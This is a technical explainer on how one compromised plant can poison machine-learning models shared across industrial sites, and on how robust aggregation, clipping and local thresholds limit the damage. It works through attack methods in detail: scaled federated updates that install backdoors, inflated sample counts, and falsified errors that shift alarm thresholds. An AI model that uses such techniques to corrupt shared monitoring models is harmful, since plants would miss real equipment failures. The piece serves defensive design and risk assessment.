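# Shared models trained on many industrial plants: whether one compromised site can poison them all, and what robust aggregation protects

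## How one model comes to be trained on many plants

A shared industrial model is a machine-learning model trained on records from several plants and then used at all of them. The plants may be refineries, power stations, paper mills or bottling lines, and they may belong to one company, to rivals, or to unrelated customers of the same vendor. Each plant has sensors that measure temperature, pressure, flow and vibration, and automatic controllers that act on the measurements. The model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the formula's output comes close to what happened in a large set of recorded examples.

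Plants use such models for several jobs. Some models use recent readings from a turbine or pump to estimate its remaining useful life, which is how long it can run before it fails. Anomaly detectors learn a machine's normal pattern and raise an alert when readings depart from it. Soft sensors estimate a quantity that no instrument measures continuously, such as the purity of a distillation product between laboratory samples. Other models recommend set points, the target values that controllers hold. A life estimate that is too long leaves a failing machine in service, while a bad set point changes the process itself. Predictive models of this kind are typically found in the operational layers of a plant, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight partner agencies.

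Operators pool their data mainly because failures are rare at any one plant. A model learns what a failing bearing looks like from recordings of failing bearings, and a well-run site replaces most bearings before they fail. Suppose a type of pump develops a certain fault once in ten years on average. A plant with twenty such pumps collects two examples a year, while a vendor that monitors ten thousand collects a thousand. The *Terms of Service for Process Health* from Augury, a company that sells machine monitoring to manufacturers, require customers to acknowledge that the accuracy of alerts depends heavily on the quality and amount of data and the number of fault examples.

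Soft sensors run short of data for a different reason. Theisen (2026) points out that plants have to maintain these models regularly because catalysts lose activity, instruments drift, and operators move to set points that the training data never covered. A sister plant may already have run under the missing conditions. Pooling also gives a new plant a usable model on its first day. In *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, Mitra, Nipu and colleagues (2026) found lower error on simulated aircraft engines when one model learned from every operator's data than when each operator trained alone.

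### Pooled training

The older and simpler arrangement is to copy every plant's records to one place and train a single model on them. Several parties handle each record on the way.

1. A sensor takes a reading, and a controller or gateway passes it on.
2. The site's historian, a database of time-stamped measurements, stores it. Some vendors bypass the historian with their own instruments. Augury's wireless sensors, for instance, capture vibration, temperature and magnetic field directly from the machine.
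3. The site or the vendor's device sends the readings to the vendor's cloud.
4. People or software attach labels, marking which stretches of data preceded a fault and which came from a healthy machine.
5. The vendor trains one model on the labelled records of all its customers.
6. The vendor puts the new model into service, either in its cloud, where each plant sees only the resulting alerts, or on equipment at the plants.

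Contracts assign responsibility for each step. Under the Process Health terms, the customer must capture and extract historian data at its own expense, and Augury accepts no obligation to monitor the data for accuracy or completeness. This is an ordinary commercial clause, but it means the quality of the shared training data depends on the security of each customer's historian.

The customer keeps ownership of the data and grants Augury a perpetual licence to use an anonymised form of it for research and development, including improvement of the platform. Augury's *Terms of Service (for Facilities)*, which cover its machine-monitoring devices, also make the licence exclusive and irrevocable. A site's records can therefore stay in the training set after the site has left. Once the records are anonymised, the vendor cannot remove those of a site later found to have had an intruder, unless it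 keeps a private key that links records to their origin.

### Federated learning

Many operators do not want to hand over their records. Process readings can reveal production volumes and methods, and airlines treat engine telemetry as competitive intelligence. Federated learning instead trains the model where the records are kept. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google (2016) introduced it for mobile phones in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposing that each device train on its own data and send only the resulting change in the model to a central server.

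The server treats each participant as a client, which may be a whole plant, a single machine or a gateway. A site is one plant or operator, the unit that an intruder compromises, and it can hold several clients. In the aircraft-engine experiment of Mitra and colleagues, four clients each represent an operator with the histories of 50 simulated engines. The shared model is small, with 30,018 parameters. It uses readings from 17 sensors over 30 flight cycles to estimate an engine's remaining life and predict whether failure is near.

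1. The server sends the current parameters to all four operators.
2. Each operator trains the model on its own engines, making two passes over its data.
3. Each operator subtracts the parameters it received from the parameters it now has. The difference is its update, a list of 30,018 small changes.
4. The operators send their updates to the server. The sensor readings stay where they are.
5. The server combines the four updates into one and adds the result to the shared model, which it sends out again at the start of the next round.

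The experiment repeats this for 50 rounds. The formula in step 5 is the aggregation rule, and the standard one is federated averaging, or FedAvg, from the paper by McMahan and colleagues. Write $w_t$ for the parameters at the start of round $t$, $\delta_k$ for the update from client $k$, and $n_k$ for the number of training samples that client holds. With $K$ clients taking part, the new model is

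$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\delta_k, \qquad n = \sum_{k=1}^{K} n_k .$$

This is a weighted mean, in which a client with twice the data gets twice the weight. For example, four plants with 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 samples have weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. If their updates to one parameter are +0.10, +0.20, 0 and −0.05, the parameter changes by 0.01 + 0.04 + 0 − 0.02 = +0.03. The server does the same for every other parameter, and it never receives the records behind an update.

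Averaging the parameters of separately trained networks generally doesn't work. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition networks that had started from different random parameters, the resulting network performed badly. When the two networks started from the same parameters and trained on different data, their average did better on the full training set than either of them. FedAvg relies on this, so the server starts every round by sending all clients the same model.

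Much of the research on federated learning is about phones, and federations of plants differ from those of phones in ways that matter for security. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) gives typical sizes for federations of phones and of organisations. A phone system has a million to ten billion devices and picks 50 to 5,000 for each round. Each phone will probably take part only once in a training task, and the server cannot address it individually. A federation of organisations has 2 to 100 members, all of which can take part in every round, and the server can address each by name.

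Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* that if the server picks a tenth of the clients at random each round, a particular compromised phone has a one in 100,000 chance (0.1 to the fifth power) of being picked five rounds running. A compromised plant in a four-plant scheme takes part in all five. They also object, reasonably, to experiments in which 20 to 50 per cent of clients are malicious, because an attacker would have to break into a huge number of phones to reach that share. With four plants, however, breaking into one is enough to reach 25 per cent. Their overall finding, that laboratory tests often overstate the danger of poisoning, comes from settings with many devices and random selection, so a plant operator should not rely on it.

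### How far industry uses shared models

Pooled training across customers is in commercial use, most clearly in machine-health monitoring. Augury (2021) reported a dataset of more than 50 million hours of recordings from over 80,000 machines, labelled by trained experts, and claimed that accuracy rises with volume. A later, undated Augury page gives more than 1.1 billion hours of monitoring. The company also describes its machine-health AI as trained by industry experts and by "the world's largest data library". These are marketing claims, and the accuracy figures are not independent measurements. But a vendor has little reason to lie about whether one customer's machines contribute to another's diagnoses, and the licence terms are consistent with such pooling. Augury pairs its automatic diagnoses with human vibration analysts. How much this protects against a false "healthy" depends on whether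 the analysts also look at machines that raised no alert.

In turbine and power-plant monitoring, by contrast, the energy-equipment maker GE Vernova sells software, SmartSignal, that trains a separate model for each machine on that machine's own history, as GE Vernova (2024) and the company's *Predictive Analytics Software* describe. GE Vernova's staff use it to watch more than 7,000 critical assets for customers. The software is based on over 340 "blueprints", templates for types of equipment, some of which the company builds with customers (GE Vernova, 2024). Customers share the template, with its list of known failure modes. A false reading at one site would corrupt that site's own model first, and would reach other sites only if it got into a blueprint. GE Vernova's *Intelligence at Work* describes a planned closer link, a generative-AI layer that will draw its repair recommendations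 partly from the case history of past failures.

The newest candidates are time-series foundation models, large networks that a developer trains in advance on many series of measurements and then adapts to a particular plant, sometimes by training only a small final layer. The name covers very different degrees of sharing. In *Introducing the Imubit Foundation Process Model*, Cohen, chief executive of Imubit, which sells optimisation software to process plants, uses the term for deep-learning models that plants train on large amounts of their own process data. IBM's *How foundation models can help make steel and cement production more sustainable* reports promising research results with models built for one process domain, such as cement kilns. Cognite's *GTC 2026 Wrap Up* recounts a demonstration of an NVIDIA time-series model inside Cognite's industrial data platform, which is evidence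 only of a working demonstration. SUPCON, a Chinese automation supplier, has a product on the market, TPT, which it launched in June 2024 and followed with a second version in August 2025, according to Deutsche Bank's analyst note *工业AI采用加速,支持更高估值;买入* (2026). The launch dates don't establish that the model was trained on several customers' records, and a prospective buyer of any of these products would need to ask the vendor about that.

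Federated learning between organisations is further behind. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people between May and September 2025 and concluded that adoption "remains limited in practice". Real deployments do exist, since they list 11 of the 21 at the production stage and 10 at proof of concept. The obstacles their interviewees described were mostly trust, contracts, privacy law and the difficulty of building a common data pipeline. The study is only indirect evidence about plants, because the interviewees came from healthcare, finance, machine-learning research and platforms that serve several fields, with no category for manufacturing. In 2019, Avent and colleagues listed smart manufacturing among the uses that others had "proposed or described". Work on machine prognostics since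 then relies heavily on simulated data. Six of the nine earlier studies that Mitra and colleagues compared with their own used NASA's simulated engine datasets.

Operators who want to start a federation can use off-the-shelf software. Chen and colleagues compared 14 federated-learning platforms from companies and universities. All 14 offer FedAvg, but only three, from IBM, Alibaba and the Flower project, list an aggregation rule designed to withstand malicious clients.

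### Poisoning and backdoors

An intruder who controls one site can try to corrupt the model that every site runs, which is called poisoning. Data poisoning corrupts the readings or labels from which the model learns, and it works under both arrangements. Update poisoning, which exists only in federated learning, means sending the server a false update directly and requires control of the client's training software. The intruder may want only to worsen predictions everywhere, which the other sites have a fair chance of noticing. A backdoor is harder to notice because it is a learned fault that shows only when the input contains a chosen pattern, the trigger. In the version that Mitra and colleagues studied, the model labels a failing engine "not faulty" when the trigger is present and otherwise performs normally, so a test on ordinary data does not reveal the fault. Almost all the earlier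 research on federated prognostics that they surveyed assumed every operator was honest.

The main technical defence in federated learning is robust aggregation, which replaces the weighted mean with a rule designed to limit the effect of a minority of arbitrary updates. Anyone who designs, joins or judges a shared model needs to know how much one compromised site can change the model that all the others run, and how much of that change robust aggregation prevents, given that honest plants also differ from one another.

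## Trace every path by which a site can change the shared model

Each plant receives the shared model's parameters, usually along with constants that scale each sensor's readings before they enter the model and a threshold above which the model's output counts as an alarm. A site that helped compute any of these numbers can change how the model behaves at the other plants. The paths are therefore easiest to list by starting from these numbers and working backwards.

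1. List every number and file that the vendor or server sends to the plants, including anything it changes between releases.
2. For each one, write down the calculation that produces it and mark every term that comes from a site.
3. Follow each marked term back to the instrument, screen or program where it starts, and note every device and account that can alter it on the way.
4. At each of those places, record what access an intruder would need and who holds an independent value to compare with the first.
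5. Do the same for information that flows back after release, such as operators' responses to alarms, because it enters the next round of training.

In their guidance, CISA and its partners ask operators to know where the plant's training data sits, who can view or modify it, and how vendors use it. An audit that covers only these points will miss the numbers that a client computes itself and reports to the server.

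### Seven paths

For a typical scheme, the procedure yields seven paths. The second and third columns below are based on how such systems are generally built, so a particular plant may differ.

| What the site supplies | Access an intruder needs | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor records | An instrument, controller, gateway or historian, or the program that exports from it | Operators, if the false values also reach their screens; otherwise an engineer who compares the export with the controller |
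| Fault labels | An account on the maintenance system or the vendor's labelling tool | The mechanic who did the repair; a storekeeper whose parts records disagree |
| Feedback on alarms | An operator's login to the vendor's dashboard | The shift that dealt with the alarm; the vendor, if one site dismisses far more alarms than the rest |
| Declared sample count | The client's training software or its settings | The server's operator, who can estimate the count from machines and running hours |
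| Normalisation statistics | The program that computes them, or the records beneath | The server's operator, if the server keeps each site's figures |
| Alarm threshold | The program that computes it, or the records beneath | The server's operator, on the same condition |
| Model update | The client's training software, or the credentials it uses to reach the server | The server's operator, unless secure aggregation hides single updates |

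If an intruder falsifies sensor readings at the instrument or controller, the false values also reach the control room and may disturb the process, so operators have a chance of noticing. If the intruder instead alters the historian, or the copy sent to the vendor, the training data is wrong but the plant runs normally and the control-room displays stay correct.

Fault labels often come from maintenance work orders, which mechanics and planners wrote for other purposes. If an intruder changes a closed pump work order from a bearing replacement to a routine inspection, the weeks of rising vibration before the repair are labeled as healthy operation. Work orders also contain accidental errors of this kind, so a deliberate one is hard to identify. The stores ledger is a useful check because it records the new bearing taken for the repair.

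Feedback on alarms may be the easiest path for an attacker. If the vendor adds every alarm that an operator marks as false to the training examples of normal operation, an intruder with a stolen dashboard login can change the shared model without entering the plant's control network.

FedAvg weights each update by the sample count the site declares, which the server can't verify because it never receives the samples. A site can also raise its count without lying, for instance by recording every second instead of every minute. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) found that limiting the size of each client's dataset was a highly effective defence against data poisoning. For plants, the server should base the limit on something it can check, such as the number of pumps under contract.

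Alarm thresholds and normalisation statistics are easy to overlook, and they can bypass the aggregation rule. Many anomaly detectors are autoencoders, networks that compress a set of readings and then rebuild it. The difference between the original and rebuilt readings, called the reconstruction error, is small when the readings resemble the training data and larger when they don't. The detector raises an alarm when this error passes a threshold.

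Published designs let clients set that threshold together in several ways. In *Federated Learning for Malware Detection in IoT Devices* (2021), each client computes a threshold on its own data, and the server averages these and sends the result to every client. In *Enhanced Federated Anomaly Detection Through Autoencoders Using Summary Statistics-Based Thresholding* (2024), clients report summary statistics, such as the mean and variance of their errors, and the server uses them to compute a global threshold. *Energy-Efficient Hierarchical Federated Anomaly Detection for the Internet of Underwater Things* (2026) pools the errors of all sensors and sets the threshold at the 99th percentile, so a site that supplies more than one per cent of the pooled errors can raise it for everyone. Under any of these designs, a site can reduce alarms at other plants by misreporting its own errors. Robust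 aggregation of model updates does not prevent this, because the attack leaves the model's parameters intact.

The underwater study also describes the remedy, letting each sensor keep its own threshold. It describes this as preferable where the sensors' data differ strongly, but uses a global threshold for simplicity. Plants differ strongly, so a local threshold is the better default for them, although a new plant needs a period of healthy running before it can set one.

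Normalisation gives a site a similar path. It usually subtracts a mean from each reading and divides by a standard deviation. If both figures are calculated from all sites' data, one site that reports a wildly variable sensor inflates the standard deviation, and a real deviation at another plant then looks small after scaling. The model partly adapts to constants the vendor fixes before training, so the danger is greater if the vendor recalculates them afterwards.

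The model update is the most direct path, because an intruder can put any number in it. The server's operator can inspect each site's update if the platform leaves them visible. Secure aggregation hides them, but according to Chen and colleagues, more than half of the industrial platforms they examined do not use it.

### Ranking the intruder's powers

The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attackers of machine-learning systems partly by whether they control the training data, its labels, the model or the source code. For a shared industrial model, the four powers an intruder might have that matter are, from weakest to strongest, falsifying readings, falsifying labels as well, controlling the local training software, and controlling that software under several client identities.

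How much an intruder gains from changing labels as well as readings depends on the model. A fault classifier learns from labelled examples, so an intruder who cannot change the labels has fewer ways to corrupt it. *PoiCGAN* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026), a study of poisoning in industrial image inspection, notes that attacks which leave the labels correct typically have low success rates. Flipping labels is more direct, but it makes the client's model behave in an obviously abnormal way. An autoencoder trained on unlabelled records has no labels to change, and whatever the intruder feeds in counts as normal.

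An attacker who controls a site's training software can both falsify its data and write its updates directly. *FLTrust* (2020) points out that any data poisoning can be turned into update poisoning by training on the false data and sending the result. Finding false data that produces a chosen update is harder. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this with a function that returns the larger of two inputs. Its gradient, the rate at which the output changes with either input, is always 0 or 1, so no false data can produce a gradient of 7, but an attacker who writes the update directly can enter 7. *Threats to Federated Learning* (2020), a survey, cites work by Bhagoji and colleagues in which a single malicious participant made the shared model misclassify chosen inputs with high confidence. According to the survey, update poisoning is much more effective than data poisoning but requires more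 skill and computing power.

This ranking faces a serious theoretical objection. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved that data poisoning can reproduce any attack on the updates in certain personalised systems, where each client keeps its own version of the model. The proof assumes that training comes close to the right answer given enough data. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) explains that the proof starts from the model the attacker wants, generates random inputs and labels them as that model would. It also reports successful attacks on linear regression and classification. Locking down the training software therefore closes the easiest route to a harmful update, but others may remain. Checking that readings obey the machine's physics would probably narrow these routes, since random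 inputs would fail.

Shejwalkar and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion by experiment. In their tests of federations of organisations, with 50 clients, data poisoning was completely ineffective even against the plain mean. They also argued that update poisoning is unlikely to be a major risk in such federations, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. The experiments covered only attacks meant to lower accuracy in general, not masked faults or backdoors, and used a much larger federation than four plants. Contracts deter a dishonest member but do little against an intruder in an honest member's network.

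A designer should assume that false data is a more common threat than false updates, though a less damaging one. Liu and colleagues describe update poisoning as more complex and costly than data poisoning, more dependent on system permissions, and easier for the server to detect. They had reason to stress this because they were proposing a data-poisoning attack, but *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* also describes data poisoning as easier to mount and harder to detect.

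An intruder can do more damage to the shared model with several identities than with one. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) compares fake clients that an attacker creates with real clients that an attacker takes over. In one experiment with 3,400 honest clients, adding 179 fake ones cut accuracy by 2.6 percentage points at an estimated cost of $179. Replacing four of the fake clients with compromised real ones raised the loss to 3.5 points and the estimated cost to $400.

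A federation of plants admits members by contract, so an outsider can't easily register a fake plant. The more likely weakness is a site that connects three gateways, which the server treats as three clients. If the aggregation rule counts clients, one intrusion at that site gives the attacker three votes. The server should tie each identity to a site and combine the updates from a site's gateways into one before it applies the rule.

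### An intruder in the vendor's server

An intruder who controls the vendor's training server can replace the finished model, alter the thresholds, or suppress alerts on their way to the plants, without needing to poison anything. NIST's account of model poisoning includes this kind of supply-chain attack, in which a supplier's component carries malicious code.

Robust aggregation can't protect against an intruder who controls the server, because it runs there and the intruder can switch it off or change its output afterwards. Research on poisoning generally leaves out this case. Shejwalkar and colleagues remark that an insider able to compromise a large share of an app's clients could probably control the server too, which puts that attacker outside the standard assumptions. Protection has to come from ordinary security at the vendor and from the plants' own checks. A risk assessment should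 therefore list the server separately from the sites and not lower its risk rating because the aggregation rule is good.

### Three aims, as the other plants would see them

An attacker may simply want to make the model worse, giving every plant more false alarms, more missed faults and less reliable estimates of equipment life. CISA warns that erroneous alarms also distract operators and can lead to further human error. A large loss of accuracy will bring complaints, but a small one may pass unnoticed. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a model that would have reached 85 per cent accuracy but reaches only 78 to 82 per cent under attack. Its owner has no benchmark and assumes the lower figure is the best achievable. A plant with few recorded failures to test the model against would find the loss at least as hard to notice. The clearest sign would be a drop in accuracy at several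 plants at once when they compare the new version with the previous one on the same records.

An attacker who masks a fault wants the model to miss one kind of failure, either always or only when a trigger is present, and to work well otherwise. The model seems good to the other plants until a machine breaks without warning, and even then the event resembles an ordinary miss. If the model misses the fault every time, a test on recorded examples of that fault will show it, provided the testers score each fault separately rather than relying on overall accuracy.

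A backdoor would pass that test, but NIST notes that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both the training data and the data the model later receives. An intruder at plant A who inserts a backdoor must also make the trigger appear in plant B's readings, which ordinarily means a second intrusion. The exception is a semantic backdoor, as Shejwalkar and colleagues call it, in which the trigger is a property that inputs can already have, such as a striped background behind a car in a photograph. The industrial equivalent would be an operating condition that plant B sometimes enters by itself.

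The remaining aim applies to detectors that guard a process against sabotage. An intruder at one site adds a manipulation of the process to the training records, so the shared detector learns it as normal. When the same manipulation later happens at another plant, the detector raises no alarm, and engineers who see poor product or unexplained wear may not connect it to an attack. Testing for this is harder than for a masked fault because there may be no recorded examples of the attack. The intruder also doesn't need to falsify any values. If they really manipulate the process at the first site, the sensors report the result accurately, and comparing the historian with the controllers reveals nothing wrong.

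### Precedents in antivirus software and spam filtering

The best-documented cases of contributors corrupting a shared system come from computer security. Antivirus companies exchange suspicious files and verdicts, partly through VirusTotal, a Google service that scans files with many companies' software. In 2010 Kaspersky Lab, a Russian antivirus firm, tested how far its rivals copied one another. According to Reuters, it created ten harmless files and reported them to VirusTotal as malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 companies had declared them dangerous. Kaspersky Lab (2015) puts the number of files at 20 and says it made the test public to draw attention to the problem.

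A rival firm, Dr.Web, ran a similar test. Its chief executive told KrebsOnSecurity (2015), a security news site, that the company sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and told the laboratory they were clean. Seven antivirus products flagged them at first, and half of the products did a week later. Both experiments are first-hand evidence that a false label from one contributor can spread when the others don't check it.

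The evidence for a deliberate campaign is weaker. In August 2015 Reuters reported that two anonymous former Kaspersky employees claimed the company had for years doctored harmless files so that competitors' products would block important software. Kaspersky denied this and said an unknown party had attacked it the same way in 2012.

There is better evidence that these attacks happened than of who carried them out. Microsoft's head of antimalware research told Reuters that in March 2013 the company's product quarantined legitimate printer code because someone had altered a copy of it to look malicious. His team later found thousands of files altered in the same way. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer case. AVG, another antivirus company, received waves of bad samples about four times a year for roughly four years. The waves stopped after AVG added special filters and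 improved its detection engine.

Spam filtering offers a closer parallel to feedback on alarms. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, described spammers who reported large amounts of spam to Gmail as "not spam" to try to shift the boundary the filter had learned. He counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, but did not say that any succeeded. He suggests several countermeasures, including a limit on how much of the training data a small group of users can supply. Gmail can set a strict limit because it has so many users, whereas each plant in a federation of four necessarily supplies a large share of the data.

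None of these cases comes from a plant, and the sources on industrial systems don't describe a similar one. CISA lists intentional data poisoning as a risk to plant data but cites no incident, and Liu and colleagues tested their attack on image datasets. The lack of a published example is little reassurance, because poisoning at a plant could go unnoticed. Microsoft learned of its problem because customers called to complain about the quarantined printer code. When a model fails to raise an alarm, no one calls, and when the machine breaks, the plant has little reason to suspect the training data.

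## Calculate how far one site can move the model

When the server combines updates with a mean, an intruder who controls one site's update can choose the result exactly. Suppose ten plants train a model and the server weights their updates equally. For one parameter, nine honest plants each send an update of +1, so their updates sum to 9. If the tenth plant also sends +1, the mean is 1. If it sends −19 instead, the mean is (9 − 19)/10 = −1, and the parameter moves by the same amount in the opposite direction.

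Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved the general result. "Byzantine" is the computing term for a participant that may send anything at all. Suppose the server multiplies each client's update $V_i$ by a fixed weight $\lambda_i$ other than zero and adds the products:

$$F = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i V_i .$$

Let $U$ be whatever result the intruder wants. The intruder controls client $n$ and sends

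$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \lambda_i V_i\Big).$$

Substituting this into the first formula cancels the honest terms, leaving $F = U$. In the example, every weight is 1/10 and $U$ is −1, which gives 10 × (−1 − 0.9) = −19.

The proof holds for any number of clients and parameters, so it covers FedAvg whatever the sample counts. It also covers schemes that give less trusted sites a smaller fixed weight, because the intruder can offset the smaller weight by sending a larger update. A weight of zero would block the attack, but Blanchard and colleagues remark that the server would first have to know which client is malicious.

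The formula assumes that the intruder knows the honest updates, but an estimate is usually good enough. Every client receives the new model each round, so it can subtract its own contribution from the change and work out what the others sent in total. Farhadkhani and colleagues built an attack that uses the previous round's total as an estimate of the current one. If the honest total in the example turned out to be 9.5 instead of 9, the intruder's −19 would still produce a mean of −0.95, close to the intended −1.

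### Replacing the model with a scaled update

A crude push of this kind wrecks the model, and the other plants will notice. In Mitra and colleagues' engine federation, a scaled-up update raised the root-mean-square error of the life estimates to about 84 in every run. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated that the same arithmetic can also install a model that works well.

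The intruder starts from the current shared model $w_t$ and trains it on ordinary data mixed with backdoor examples. This produces a model $w^*$ that does its normal job and also contains the backdoor. If the intruder sent the difference $w^* - w_t$ as an ordinary update, averaging over ten plants would shrink it to a tenth, and later rounds would soon erase it. The intruder therefore multiplies the difference by ten before sending it:

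$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{10}\Big(10\,(w^* - w_t) + \sum_{k=1}^{9}\delta_k\Big) = w^* + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{9}\delta_k .$$

Late in training the honest updates $\delta_k$ are small and partly cancel, so the new shared model is almost exactly $w^*$.

The multiplier is one divided by the client's weight. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) write it using sample counts in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* In the earlier example of four plants, an intruder needs a multiplier of 10 at the smallest plant, which has a weight of 0.1, and 2.5 at the largest, which has a weight of 0.4. A site that overstates its sample count needs a smaller multiplier, which makes its false update less conspicuous.

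Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier with 100 participants, ten of whom took part in each round. One malicious participant in one round raised accuracy on the backdoor task to almost 100 per cent. Backdoor accuracy then declined gradually, while accuracy on the main task did not change. Poisoned data without scaling failed to install the backdoor in a single round. When the attack ran for many rounds, an attacker who used the method with 1 per cent of the participants did as well as one who had 20 per cent but could only poison data.

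In a word-prediction model, backdoors inserted in the first rounds of training disappeared quickly because the honest updates were still large and overwrote them, while those inserted near the end tended to last. A vendor that refreshes a mature model every month is always in this late stage.

Scaling an update doesn't always help the attacker much. In *Curse or Redemption?* (2021), scaling by factors of 5 and 10 raised attack success only slightly and lowered the model's accuracy. A scaled update is also unusually large, so the server can use its size to defend against it.

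### What a limit on update size leaves

The usual response is clipping. The server measures the length of each update, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and shrinks any update longer than a limit $M$ until its length equals $M$. The direction stays the same:

$$\delta_k \;\rightarrow\; \frac{\delta_k}{\max(1,\ \lVert\delta_k\rVert / M)} .$$

With a limit of $M = 1.5$, the nine honest updates of +1 pass unchanged and the tenth plant's −19 is clipped to −1.5. The mean is (9 − 1.5)/10 = 0.75. The intruder can slow this parameter's change but can no longer reverse its direction. In general, replacing one honest update with a false one shifts a mean of $n$ clipped updates by at most $2M/n$, which is 0.3 here.

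This bound holds only if all plants have equal weight. If the server still weights the clipped updates by declared sample counts, and the intruder declares as many samples as the other nine plants together, the false update gets half the weight. The result is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1.5 = −0.25, so the parameter moves backwards again. A server that clips updates therefore also needs fixed weights or capped sample counts.

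The bound also applies to one round only, and an intruder at a plant takes part in all of them. Suppose the parameter already has the value that suits every honest plant, so their updates are zero. The intruder's −1.5 moves it by −0.15. The honest plants now push it back, but how hard they push depends on how much the parameter matters to their data. Let $d$ be the distance from the right value, and let each honest update undo a fraction $a$ of it. Then

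$$d_{t+1} = d_t + 0.15 - 0.9\,a\,d_t ,$$

and the distance stops growing when it reaches $1/(6a)$.

| Share of the error that each honest update undoes | Distance after 50 rounds | Final distance |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 5 per cent | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| None | 7.5 | Grows without limit |

Clipping contains the damage to parameters that honest data strongly determine. If honest data don't constrain a parameter, the intruder can keep moving it for as long as the attack continues. This helps a backdoor persist, because the honest plants' records rarely contain the trigger, so training on them does little to undo what the model has learned about it.

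Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved a related result for rules that judge each round on its own, including the median. Honest updates vary randomly, so attackers can hide a small, steady pull within that variation. The remaining error is at least on the order of $\delta\sigma^2/\mu$, where $\delta$ is the share of malicious clients, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the honest updates and $\mu$ measures how sharply error rises away from the best model. A flat region, where $\mu$ is small, again helps the attacker by raising this minimum.

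Strictly, the theorem doesn't cover one compromised plant in ten, because it requires at least $4(1 + \log t)$ malicious clients after $t$ rounds, or about 20 after 50 rounds. The remedy proposed by Karimireddy and colleagues is still useful at a smaller scale. Each client sends a running average of its updates, which reduces random variation and makes a consistent bias easier to detect.

Sun and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits, with 30 clients in each round, one of them always an attacker trying to plant a backdoor. In most rounds, 90 per cent of the honest updates had a length below 2. Clipping updates to a maximum length of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy, but a limit of 5 did not stop it.

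These limits would be weaker in a small federation. With 30 clients, a limit of 3 lets the attacker contribute at most 0.1 to the mean, and a limit of 5 allows 0.17. With ten plants training the same network, a limit of 3 would allow 0.3, well above the level at which the defence had already failed. A limit of 1 would bring this back to 0.1, but would probably shorten many honest updates too. Update lengths depend on the network, so a designer can estimate the attacker's maximum contribution by recording the lengths of honest updates over some trial rounds, choosing a limit near the top of their range, and dividing it by the number of plants. If the result is close to the size of a typical combined update, clipping alone will not do much.

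Bagdasaryan and colleagues also found that the combinations of tight clipping and added noise that stopped their backdoor greatly reduced accuracy on the main task. The attacker knew the clipping limit, because the server sends it to every participant, and scaled the false update to fit. *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022) describes an attack that was designed to defeat clipping and succeeded even when the attacker had few chances to take part. The paper still treats clipping as a necessary defence against extreme updates, and reports that rules such as the median and Krum, which replace the mean, reduced the effect of its attack.

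### A site that can only falsify its data

In pooled training there are no updates to clip, but a mean is often still at work inside the calculation. Take a soft sensor that estimates the impurity of a product from a column's temperature, with both measured as deviations from a common average. Least-squares regression, the standard way to fit a straight line, gives the slope

$$b = \frac{\sum xy}{\sum x^2} = \frac{\sum_k S_k b_k}{\sum_k S_k},$$

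where $b_k$ is the slope in site $k$'s own data and $S_k$ is the sum of its squared temperature deviations. The pooled slope is a weighted mean of the sites' slopes, and a site's weight depends on how widely its readings vary.

Suppose each of nine honest sites supplies 100 readings with a typical deviation of one degree. Each has a sum of squares of 100, making 900 in all, and each shows a slope of 1. The tenth site also supplies 100 readings, but an intruder has spread them three times as wide and reversed the relationship. Its sum of squares is 9 × 100 = 900 and its slope is −1. The pooled slope is

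$$\frac{900 \times 1 + 900 \times (-1)}{1{,}800} = 0 .$$

One site in ten has cancelled what the model learned from the other nine, so the soft sensor no longer responds to temperature. With an ordinary spread, the same false slope would have reduced the result only to (900 − 100)/1,000 = 0.8.

A cap on the number of records would not have helped, because the site supplied no more than the others. Giving each site equal weight would limit the damage to 0.8, but it would also reduce the influence of an honest site that has run over a wide range of temperatures. Such a site provides more information than any other, and its unusual conditions may be the reason the plants pooled their data. It is better to check first whether the plant ran at those temperatures, by comparing the readings with an independent record such as the controller's log.

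Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that in one kind of personalised linear regression, a single false data point can move the shared model to any value the attacker chooses. The size of the input must grow in proportion to the number of users, and the answer attached to it must grow with the square of that number, so a basic check for outliers could catch it. They also point out that the attacker can instead use many points of ordinary size, but the number needed grows with the square of the number of users. Protecting against both attacks therefore requires a limit on the number of records as well as a range check.

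Alarm thresholds are even easier to move. Suppose ten sites each supply 10,000 windows, which are short stretches of readings. An anomaly detector computes one reconstruction error for each window. The vendor pools the 100,000 errors and sets the alarm threshold at the 99.5th percentile, so 500 errors lie above it. If an intruder at one site supplies just over 500 windows with very large errors, those errors fill all the places above the threshold, and the threshold itself falls among them. The intruder can then choose the threshold using about 5 per cent of one site's data, or 0.5 per cent of the total.

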